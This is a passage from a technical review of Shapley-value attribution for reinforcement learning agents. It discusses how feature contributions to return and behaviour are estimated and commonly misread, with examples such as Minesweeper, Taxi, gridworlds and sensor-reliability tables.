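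A further experiment removed the imitation network and trained the attribution network with $\pi(a \mid s')$ in place of $\pi_C(a \mid s)$, choosing one matching state $s'$ at random each time. Single samples are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. For behaviour in Mastermind-222, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact values of $\pi_C$. It saves little time for return, because the value network takes up most of the training, and it works only with the on-policy version. It also requires finding matching states, which the imitation network avoids.

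### An independent test of masked networks

*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of estimating what an agent would predict from partial information. One trains a separate network on masked inputs after the agent has finished learning, much as FastSVERL does. The other uses an agent that learns from masked inputs from the start and forms a belief about the hidden features. The tests used noughts and crosses and a 16-square Minesweeper board, where exact values are available.

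The contributions from the separate network had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.66 with the exact values, compared with 0.67 to 0.80 for the agent with built-in beliefs. These are prediction contributions to an action's expected return, so they don't test FastSVERL's value network. Farhadyar and colleagues also summed over all coalitions, so the errors didn't come from an attribution network. The main difficulty seems to be estimating the coalition values. When they replaced each method's estimates with averages over matching boards from a sample of 10,000, the methods' correlations differed by at most 0.06.

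The results suggest that a network trained on masked inputs can get the order of the features noticeably wrong even with 9 or 16 features. Building masking into the agent did not weaken it, unlike in the Connect Four experiments. The agent won 75.5% of its Minesweeper games, against 49.5% for a simpler agent trained on masked inputs. But this approach can't explain an existing agent that was trained normally.

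Farhadyar and colleagues say that larger problems would need a method like FastSVERL, but they did not run it. No independent replication of FastSVERL's return results seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### Grouping features

Using fewer players also reduces the computation. Beechey and colleagues suggest groupShapley, a supervised learning method that hides or reveals a whole group of features at once. If each guess in the largest Mastermind game forms a group with its clues, the number of coalitions falls from 69 billion to 64. The result is also easier to read because it gives one contribution for each guess.

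The contribution of a group is not generally the sum of its members' contributions. If any one of three road signs is enough to raise the return by 5, each gets 5/3. If two of them form a group, the group and the remaining sign each get 2.5, although the vehicle and the signs are unchanged. Groups should therefore reflect the question, such as which sensor might fail, and the user should choose them before seeing the results.

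Images need some reduction of this kind. *ReShap* uses a neural network to compress four Atari frames of 84 × 84 pixels into 16 numbers, then calculates behaviour contributions for those numbers. This makes the calculation manageable, but the learned numbers have no obvious meaning, so a user who finds that the ninth matters most still has to work out what it represents. Groups of pixels that show a known object would be easier to interpret, though the groups would have to be updated as the object moves around the screen.

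### Continuous states

When features vary continuously, exact matches almost never occur. An imitation network can still estimate $\pi_C$ by generalising from similar states, and the kernel method of Li and colleagues explicitly does the same. The quality of the estimates depends on how well the recorded states cover the space. Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL only in problems with discrete states.

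If the agent never returns to exactly the same state, the ordinary action values can replace FastSVERL's special value network. But local contributions are usually close to zero in such problems, and FastSVERL does not estimate the global ones, which would be more informative.

For policies that choose continuous actions from a normal distribution, Beechey and colleagues define the partial-information policy by averaging the means of those distributions over the matching states. Suppose a car steers left around an obstacle in half of the matching states and right in the other half. The averaged policy steers straight into the obstacle. The sampling procedure would instead pick one matching state and steer left or right, avoiding the obstacle. The two rules can give very different returns, so the user has to decide which one represents the agent when features are hidden.

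## What may a reader conclude from a contribution about the agent's decisions?

Even an exact contribution is easy to misread. In state 1 of the five-state gridworld, the $x$ coordinate has a local contribution of +4. This means that if the agent lost both coordinates whenever it was in state 1 and then got them back in a random order, getting $x$ back would raise the expected return from that state by 4 on average. This reading assumes that the agent sees both coordinates in every other state, and that conditional removal correctly describes how it acts on a partial view.

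That average combines a gain of 6 when $y$ is missing with a gain of 2 when $y$ is visible. An engineer who wants to know the effect of losing only the $x$ sensor needs the gain of 2, not the average.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) draws on psychological research which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. When Shapley values explain a prediction, the contrast is with the model's average prediction, which may be one that nobody expected and no input produces. When they explain return, the contrast is more concrete, because one can simulate an agent that sees nothing in state 1. But few users have that contrast in mind. They are more likely to ask about one broken sensor, or why the agent went East instead of North.

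### Zero, negative and large contributions

An agent can use a variable whose contribution is zero. The vehicle at the first road junction, for example, follows the arrow but gains nothing from it.

A zero can also come from effects that cancel. Take an invented robot with a position reading and a speed reading:

| Readings visible | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Position only | 8 |
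| Speed only | 3 |
| Both | 10 |

Adding speed before position lowers the return by 2, and adding it after position raises the return by 2, so speed's contribution, the average of the two, is zero. Position gets credit for the whole gain of 5. Yet if the speed sensor failed while the position sensor kept working, the robot's return would fall by 2.

A variable can affect what happens and still have a contribution of zero because, as *BXRL* notes, the agent's decisions may not depend on it. For example, a headwind may determine whether a delivery drone arrives on time, but if the drone flies the same route at full power in any wind, a wind reading contributes nothing. If the operator retrained the drone to wait for calmer weather, the reading could become valuable without any change in the wind.

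A user can tell which kind of zero a contribution is by looking at the coalition values. If revealing the feature never changes the return, whatever else the agent sees, then hiding it doesn't lower the return. An exact calculation of the contributions already produces all of these values, so there is little reason not to publish them too.

Negative contributions are just as easy to misread. If the robot's return with speed alone were 2 instead of 3, speed would have a contribution of −0.5, but the return would still fall by 2 if the speed sensor failed, so removing the sensor would be a mistake. Removal does help the badly trained agent that always opens the wrong door, which does better without its light. A reader needs the leave-one-out score to tell these cases apart, because the contribution is negative in both.

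A large positive contribution doesn't mean that the variable causes the reward, or that more of it would be better. Kumar and colleagues give an example from prediction. A model scores people by $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2 and the average score is 0, so their $x$ contributes +2. Increasing $x$ would still lower their score, because the score is highest at $x = 1$.

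Similarly, a large contribution from a car's speed reading measures the benefit of knowing the speed and does not imply that the car should go faster. Beechey and colleagues warned in 2025 that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. The values support one narrow causal claim, because each marginal contribution is the change in return from replacing one partial-information policy with another. That claim is about what information the agent can see, not how the agent uses it.

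### Minesweeper and a test that could not fail

Beechey and colleagues' largest worked example, a version of Minesweeper, shows how quickly people read more into a contribution than it means. The player opens the squares of a 4 × 4 board that hides two mines. Each square is a feature, and its value is either "unopened" or the number of mines next to it. In the 2023 paper, opening a mine ends the game with a reward of −20, and every other move earns 0.

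On the first of the example's two successive boards, the visible numbers show where one mine is and leave two possible positions for the other. The agent then opens square (4, 2), and the number there shows where the second mine is. On both boards, (4, 2) contributes far more to the return than any other square. Beechey and colleagues say this is because many squares help locate the first mine, but only (4, 2) can locate the second.

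That makes sense for the second board, but on the first board (4, 2) is still unopened, so the agent can't yet learn anything from it about the second mine. A contribution measures the benefit of seeing a square as it is now, not the benefit of what it will show after the next move. A better explanation is that the agent needs to know that (4, 2) is unopened in order to open it. If the agent can't see the square, it averages over boards where (4, 2) is already open and where it would choose a different move, so it is less likely to make the best move.

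On the second board, the two squares that hide mines contributed negatively to expected return. Beechey and colleagues suggested that seeing these squares unopened makes the agent more likely to open them. They stressed that such a hypothesis needs testing, and tested it with behaviour attribution. On both boards, every unopened square contributed positively to the probability that the agent would open it, which they took as support for the hypothesis.

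But this test could not have come out any other way. The agent never opens a square that is already open. If $a_i$ is the action of opening square $i$, all the boards on which the agent might choose $a_i$ are boards where $i$ is unopened. Conditional removal therefore gives

$$\pi_{C \cup \{i\}}(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\pi_C(a_i \mid s)}{P(i \text{ is unopened} \mid s_C)} \;\geq\; \pi_C(a_i \mid s).$$

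Seeing that a square is unopened can never lower the probability that the agent opens it, whichever other squares are visible, even after rescaling to exclude unavailable moves. So any agent that obeys the rules would have passed the test, including one for which the hypothesis was false.

A more demanding test would use the action values. On the second board the agent can work out where both mines are, so if it plays without error from then on, every safe move is worth 0 and every mine is worth −20. No position can recur, so the shortcut from the local calculation applies:

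$$\phi_i(v_s) = -20\,\big(\phi_i^{M_1} + \phi_i^{M_2}\big).$$

Here $\phi_i^{M_1}$ and $\phi_i^{M_2}$ are square $i$'s contributions to the probabilities of opening the first and second mines. A square has a negative contribution exactly when seeing it makes the agent more likely to hit a mine. The published argument covers only the mine under the square itself, though the 2023 paper plots the contributions to every available move.

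The first board shows why the other moves matter. Seeing square (3, 2), which hides the first mine, makes the agent more likely to open it, but the square's contribution there is not negative. Beechey and colleagues found that seeing the square raises the probability of opening (4, 2), the best move, by much more.

### Taxi and the swapped coordinates

In Taxi, the agent loses 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off the passenger at the wrong moment. The state has four features: the taxi's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. In one published example, the taxi is driving south towards the passenger.

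The 2023 paper reported that $y$ contributed much more to the return than $x$ because seeing $y$ removes the risk of a penalty. An agent that sees $x = 4$ but not $y$ might be in any of five squares, and in one of them it would try to pick up the passenger, so it risks the penalty of 10.

In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. In the corrected results, $x$ contributes more than $y$. They say the earlier discussion was not entirely incorrect, since the risk of a wrong pick-up may well be real, but that it considered only some of the feature combinations. With four features, $y$ can join eight coalitions, and the comparison in which the agent already sees only $x$ has a weight of just one twelfth in the contribution of $y$.

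The corrected order is just as easy to explain. The taxi is already in the passenger's column, so an agent that can't see $x$ might drive sideways out of it. This explanation is also plausible and untested. If people can explain a result and its opposite equally well, their explanation is not evidence that the result is right.

A rough expectation is also a weak check. The same paper's global contributions for the gridworld were miscalculated but still matched the stated expectation, which was only that $x$ would contribute more than $y$.

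Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson that found the same habit in a company's data science team. Managers approved of a model because its most heavily weighted features matched their business intuition. When other features did not, a data scientist reminded them that models use complex mathematics to find things people may not know. Features therefore counted in the model's favour whether or not they matched intuition.

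One safeguard is to write down the expected ranking and the reasons for it before seeing the contributions. Another is to show people the true contributions alongside a set with the values swapped and ask which set is true. If they can't tell, their explanations of the true contributions deserve little weight.

### Duplicate variables

Critics of Shapley explanations have mostly focused on prediction models, so some of their objections apply to return better than others. Kumar and colleagues' objection about duplicate features applies fully. If a model has two features and we add an exact copy of one, the contributions of both original features can change, even though the model's output stays the same for every real input.

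In state 1 of the gridworld, $x$ contributes 4 and $y$ contributes 2. If the agent has several identical sensors for $y$, these contributions change, even though the returns for each combination of information do not.

| Number of $y$ sensors | Contribution of $x$ | Each $y$ sensor | All $y$ sensors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

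With four sensors, the $y$ coordinate seems to matter more than $x$, because in a random order at least one of the $y$ sensors is likely to come before $x$. The agent still needs $x$ as much as before. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore check that their inputs divide the information in the same way.

Frye and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. A reading that merely copies an earlier one then gets a contribution of zero. Beechey and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of SVERL. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the user knows about the causes. But a robot's designer often knows which sensor readings the software computes from others.

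### Does linearity make sense for returns?

Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity axiom, which they use in a simpler form called additivity. They quote a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and nullity. They object that the sum of two games often has no particular meaning, so there is little reason to require contributions to add up across games.

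For agents, Beechey and colleagues state the axiom in terms of two policies. A feature's contribution to a weighted sum of the policies' returns must equal the same weighted sum of its contributions to each return. This is a less natural requirement than it sounds, because an agent that chooses randomly between two policies at each decision does not generally earn the average of their returns. Suppose a robot passes two forks and reaches a prize of 10 only if it takes the same side at both. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 10, so the average of their returns is 10. A robot that tosses a coin at each fork takes the same side only half the time, so it earns 5 on average. The average of 10 is the expected return of a robot that tosses one coin at the start and sticks to the result. Action probabilities do average when an agent tosses a coin at each decision, so the axiom suits behaviour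 attribution better than performance attribution.

Linearity has a better justification if we apply it to rewards. The driving agent in *BXRL* receives the following reward at each step:

$$r = -1 \times \text{collision} + 0.4 \times \text{speed} + 0.1 \times \text{lane}.$$

Collision is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Once the agent is trained, its partial-information policies do not depend on the reward, so the return for every coalition is the sum of a collision part, a speed part and a lane part. It is reasonable to require a feature's contributions to these parts to add up to its total contribution. If a feature contributes +3 through speed and −2 through collisions, its total is +1, but a safety engineer would want to see both numbers.

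Another of Kumar and colleagues' criticisms matters less here. They point out that when a model multiplies independent inputs with averages of zero, every input gets the same contribution, even if one value is far larger than the rest. That is a problem for someone who wants to know which value had the most influence. But if an agent needs every digit of a code to open a safe, each digit is equally necessary, so a 9 should not get more credit than a 1.

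### Can a contribution predict the effect of a change?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what users can infer about a model's response to changes in its inputs, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or whether the output is sensitive to that feature at all. The theorems cover methods, including SHAP, that are both "complete", meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its average, and "linear", meaning that in a model without interactions each feature's contribution depends only on its own term.

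For such methods, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that users who infer from a contribution how a model responds to a change in an input can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. For any contribution, there are models that share it but respond to the change in completely different ways. The result requires a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and inputs that are continuous or take more than a few values. It does not cover linear models, for example, whose contributions are informative.

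A zero contribution doesn't justify concluding that a variable has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this mistake, in which researchers studying clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

The theorems apply to SHAP values for an agent's value network, but not directly to SVERL-P, which isn't complete in their sense. In state 1 of the gridworld, for example, the SVERL-P contributions add up to 6, but the agent's return there minus its average return is −1.71.

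The warning still holds at the second road junction, where conditional removal gives the arrow a contribution of 2.5 whether a vehicle follows the arrow or the distance when the two disagree. If a vandal turns the arrow round, the vehicle that follows the arrow drives off the map and its return falls from 9 to −1, while the one that follows the distance still earns 9. A reader therefore cannot conclude from the contribution of 2.5 whether turning the arrow would lower a vehicle's return by 10 or leave it unchanged.

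Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly, many times, on inputs that differ in the relevant way. For the vehicles, that means testing them in a simulator with the altered sign.

### Credit for variables that the agent can do without

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a more fundamental objection. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees a model's prediction but would not if any member were removed. Other features are irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values, relevant ones have values of zero, and an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no inputs.

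The same thing can happen with returns. For example, an agent might earn 10 if it can read both a map and a compass, 9 if it can read a radio beacon but not both of the others, and 0 otherwise. The map and the compass together are the only minimal set that secures the full return, so the beacon is irrelevant by this definition. But the Shapley values are 6 for the beacon and 2 each for the map and the compass.

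*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the fault lies in counting sets of features that should be excluded. Whether that is a fault here depends on what the user wants to know. Minimal sets, not Shapley values, are the right tool for finding out which readings secure the full 10. But if readings sometimes fail, the beacon is valuable because it preserves 9 of the 10 points when the map or the compass is missing. The definition of relevance treats a return of 9 as no better than 0. That makes sense for predictions, which are either the same or different, but returns come in degrees. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read contributions as a list of what the agent needs, but it doesn't show that they are wrong as averages over missing information.

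*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated and several different models perform equally well. Roughly, a ranking can't reflect what each model does, stay the same across equally good models and also place one of any two features above the other. For the road-sign vehicles, the ranking under marginal removal could change if the company retrained its vehicle, while conditional removal gives a stable result that is only a tie.

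### Testing explanations by changing the game

Researchers faced similar problems with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that most affect an agent's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how people used these maps to explain agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They then turned claims about Atari games into hypotheses and tested them by changing the game and checking whether the agent responded as the explanation implied. They examined three kinds of saliency map and concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

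Hilton and colleagues' experiment a year later, in which they blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws, put an explanation to a similar test.

Return contributions have an advantage over saliency maps because they already come from simulated interventions, but repeating those simulations would only check the arithmetic. To test the assumption about missing information, one could disconnect a real sensor and compare the drop in return with the predicted drop. To test an explanation such as the one for Taxi, one could hide $y$ and count how often the agent attempts a wrong pick-up.

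### Do contributions help people understand agents?

No published user study seems to have tested return attributions. Beechey and colleagues called for such studies in 2025. *BXRL* cites a survey by Milani and colleagues (2024) that found that papers on explaining agents seldom evaluate whether people can understand the explanations.

The closest recent study is in *ReShap*, published in November 2026. Its 50 participants received states from MsPacman and a decision tree that imitates the agent, worked out which action the tree would choose in four cases, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. They did not evaluate Shapley values. The task tests whether people can follow a decision tree, not whether they understand the original agent, and the study had no comparison group that received a different explanation or none. The printed tree starts by checking whether feature 13 is above 0.81,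 but the four questions list only features 2, 4 and 12, mostly with values in the thousands, so the participants probably used a different tree.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has a stronger design, though its explanations come from a model of how the environment changes and not from feature attribution. Of its 70 participants, 37 were randomly assigned to receive explanations and 33 to a control group that received none. The agent had to gather ingredients and complete a recipe. One hypothesis was that the explanations would help people recognise why the agent had failed. A question about why the agent failed has a right answer, so it is more informative than a trust rating.

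Studies of SHAP for prediction models give some reason for caution. Kumar et al. report that Kaur et al. (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts et al. (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Return contributions might be easier to understand because they are in units of reward, or harder because they also depend on an assumption about how the agent acts on partial information.

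### Where contributions can be useful

An operator with a limited budget could use global contributions to decide which sensors to examine first, but should check the coalition returns before spending money. In the map, compass and beacon example, suppose that each sensor works with probability $q$, independently of the others. Making one sensor completely reliable raises the expected return by

$$\text{beacon: } 9(1-q)(1-q^2), \qquad \text{map or compass: } q(1-q)(10 - 9q).$$

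| Each sensor fails | Gain from protecting the beacon | Gain from protecting the map or compass |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 3.38 | 1.38 |
| One time in ten | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| One time in a hundred | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The beacon has the largest contribution, but protecting it is the best choice only if sensors fail more than one time in ten. If failures are rarer, it is better to protect the map or the compass. A reader can work this out from the returns used to calculate the contributions, but not from the contributions alone.

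Contributions can also suggest which hypothesis to test next. A negative contribution, or a large one for a feature nobody thought important, gives a developer a specific state and feature to investigate. The developer can then compare the action probabilities with and without that feature's value, predict what the agent will do in a changed situation, and run the agent there to test the prediction. As the Minesweeper example shows, it's worth checking first that the test could rule out a wrong hypothesis.

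A variable's contribution to expected return cannot establish whether an agent ignores that variable. The contribution can be zero even if the variable changes the agent's actions, as long as those changes don't affect expected return, and it can be nonzero even if the policy never uses the variable. An auditor should change the variable while keeping the other inputs fixed and see whether the agent's actions change, then check separately whether other inputs could serve as proxies for it.
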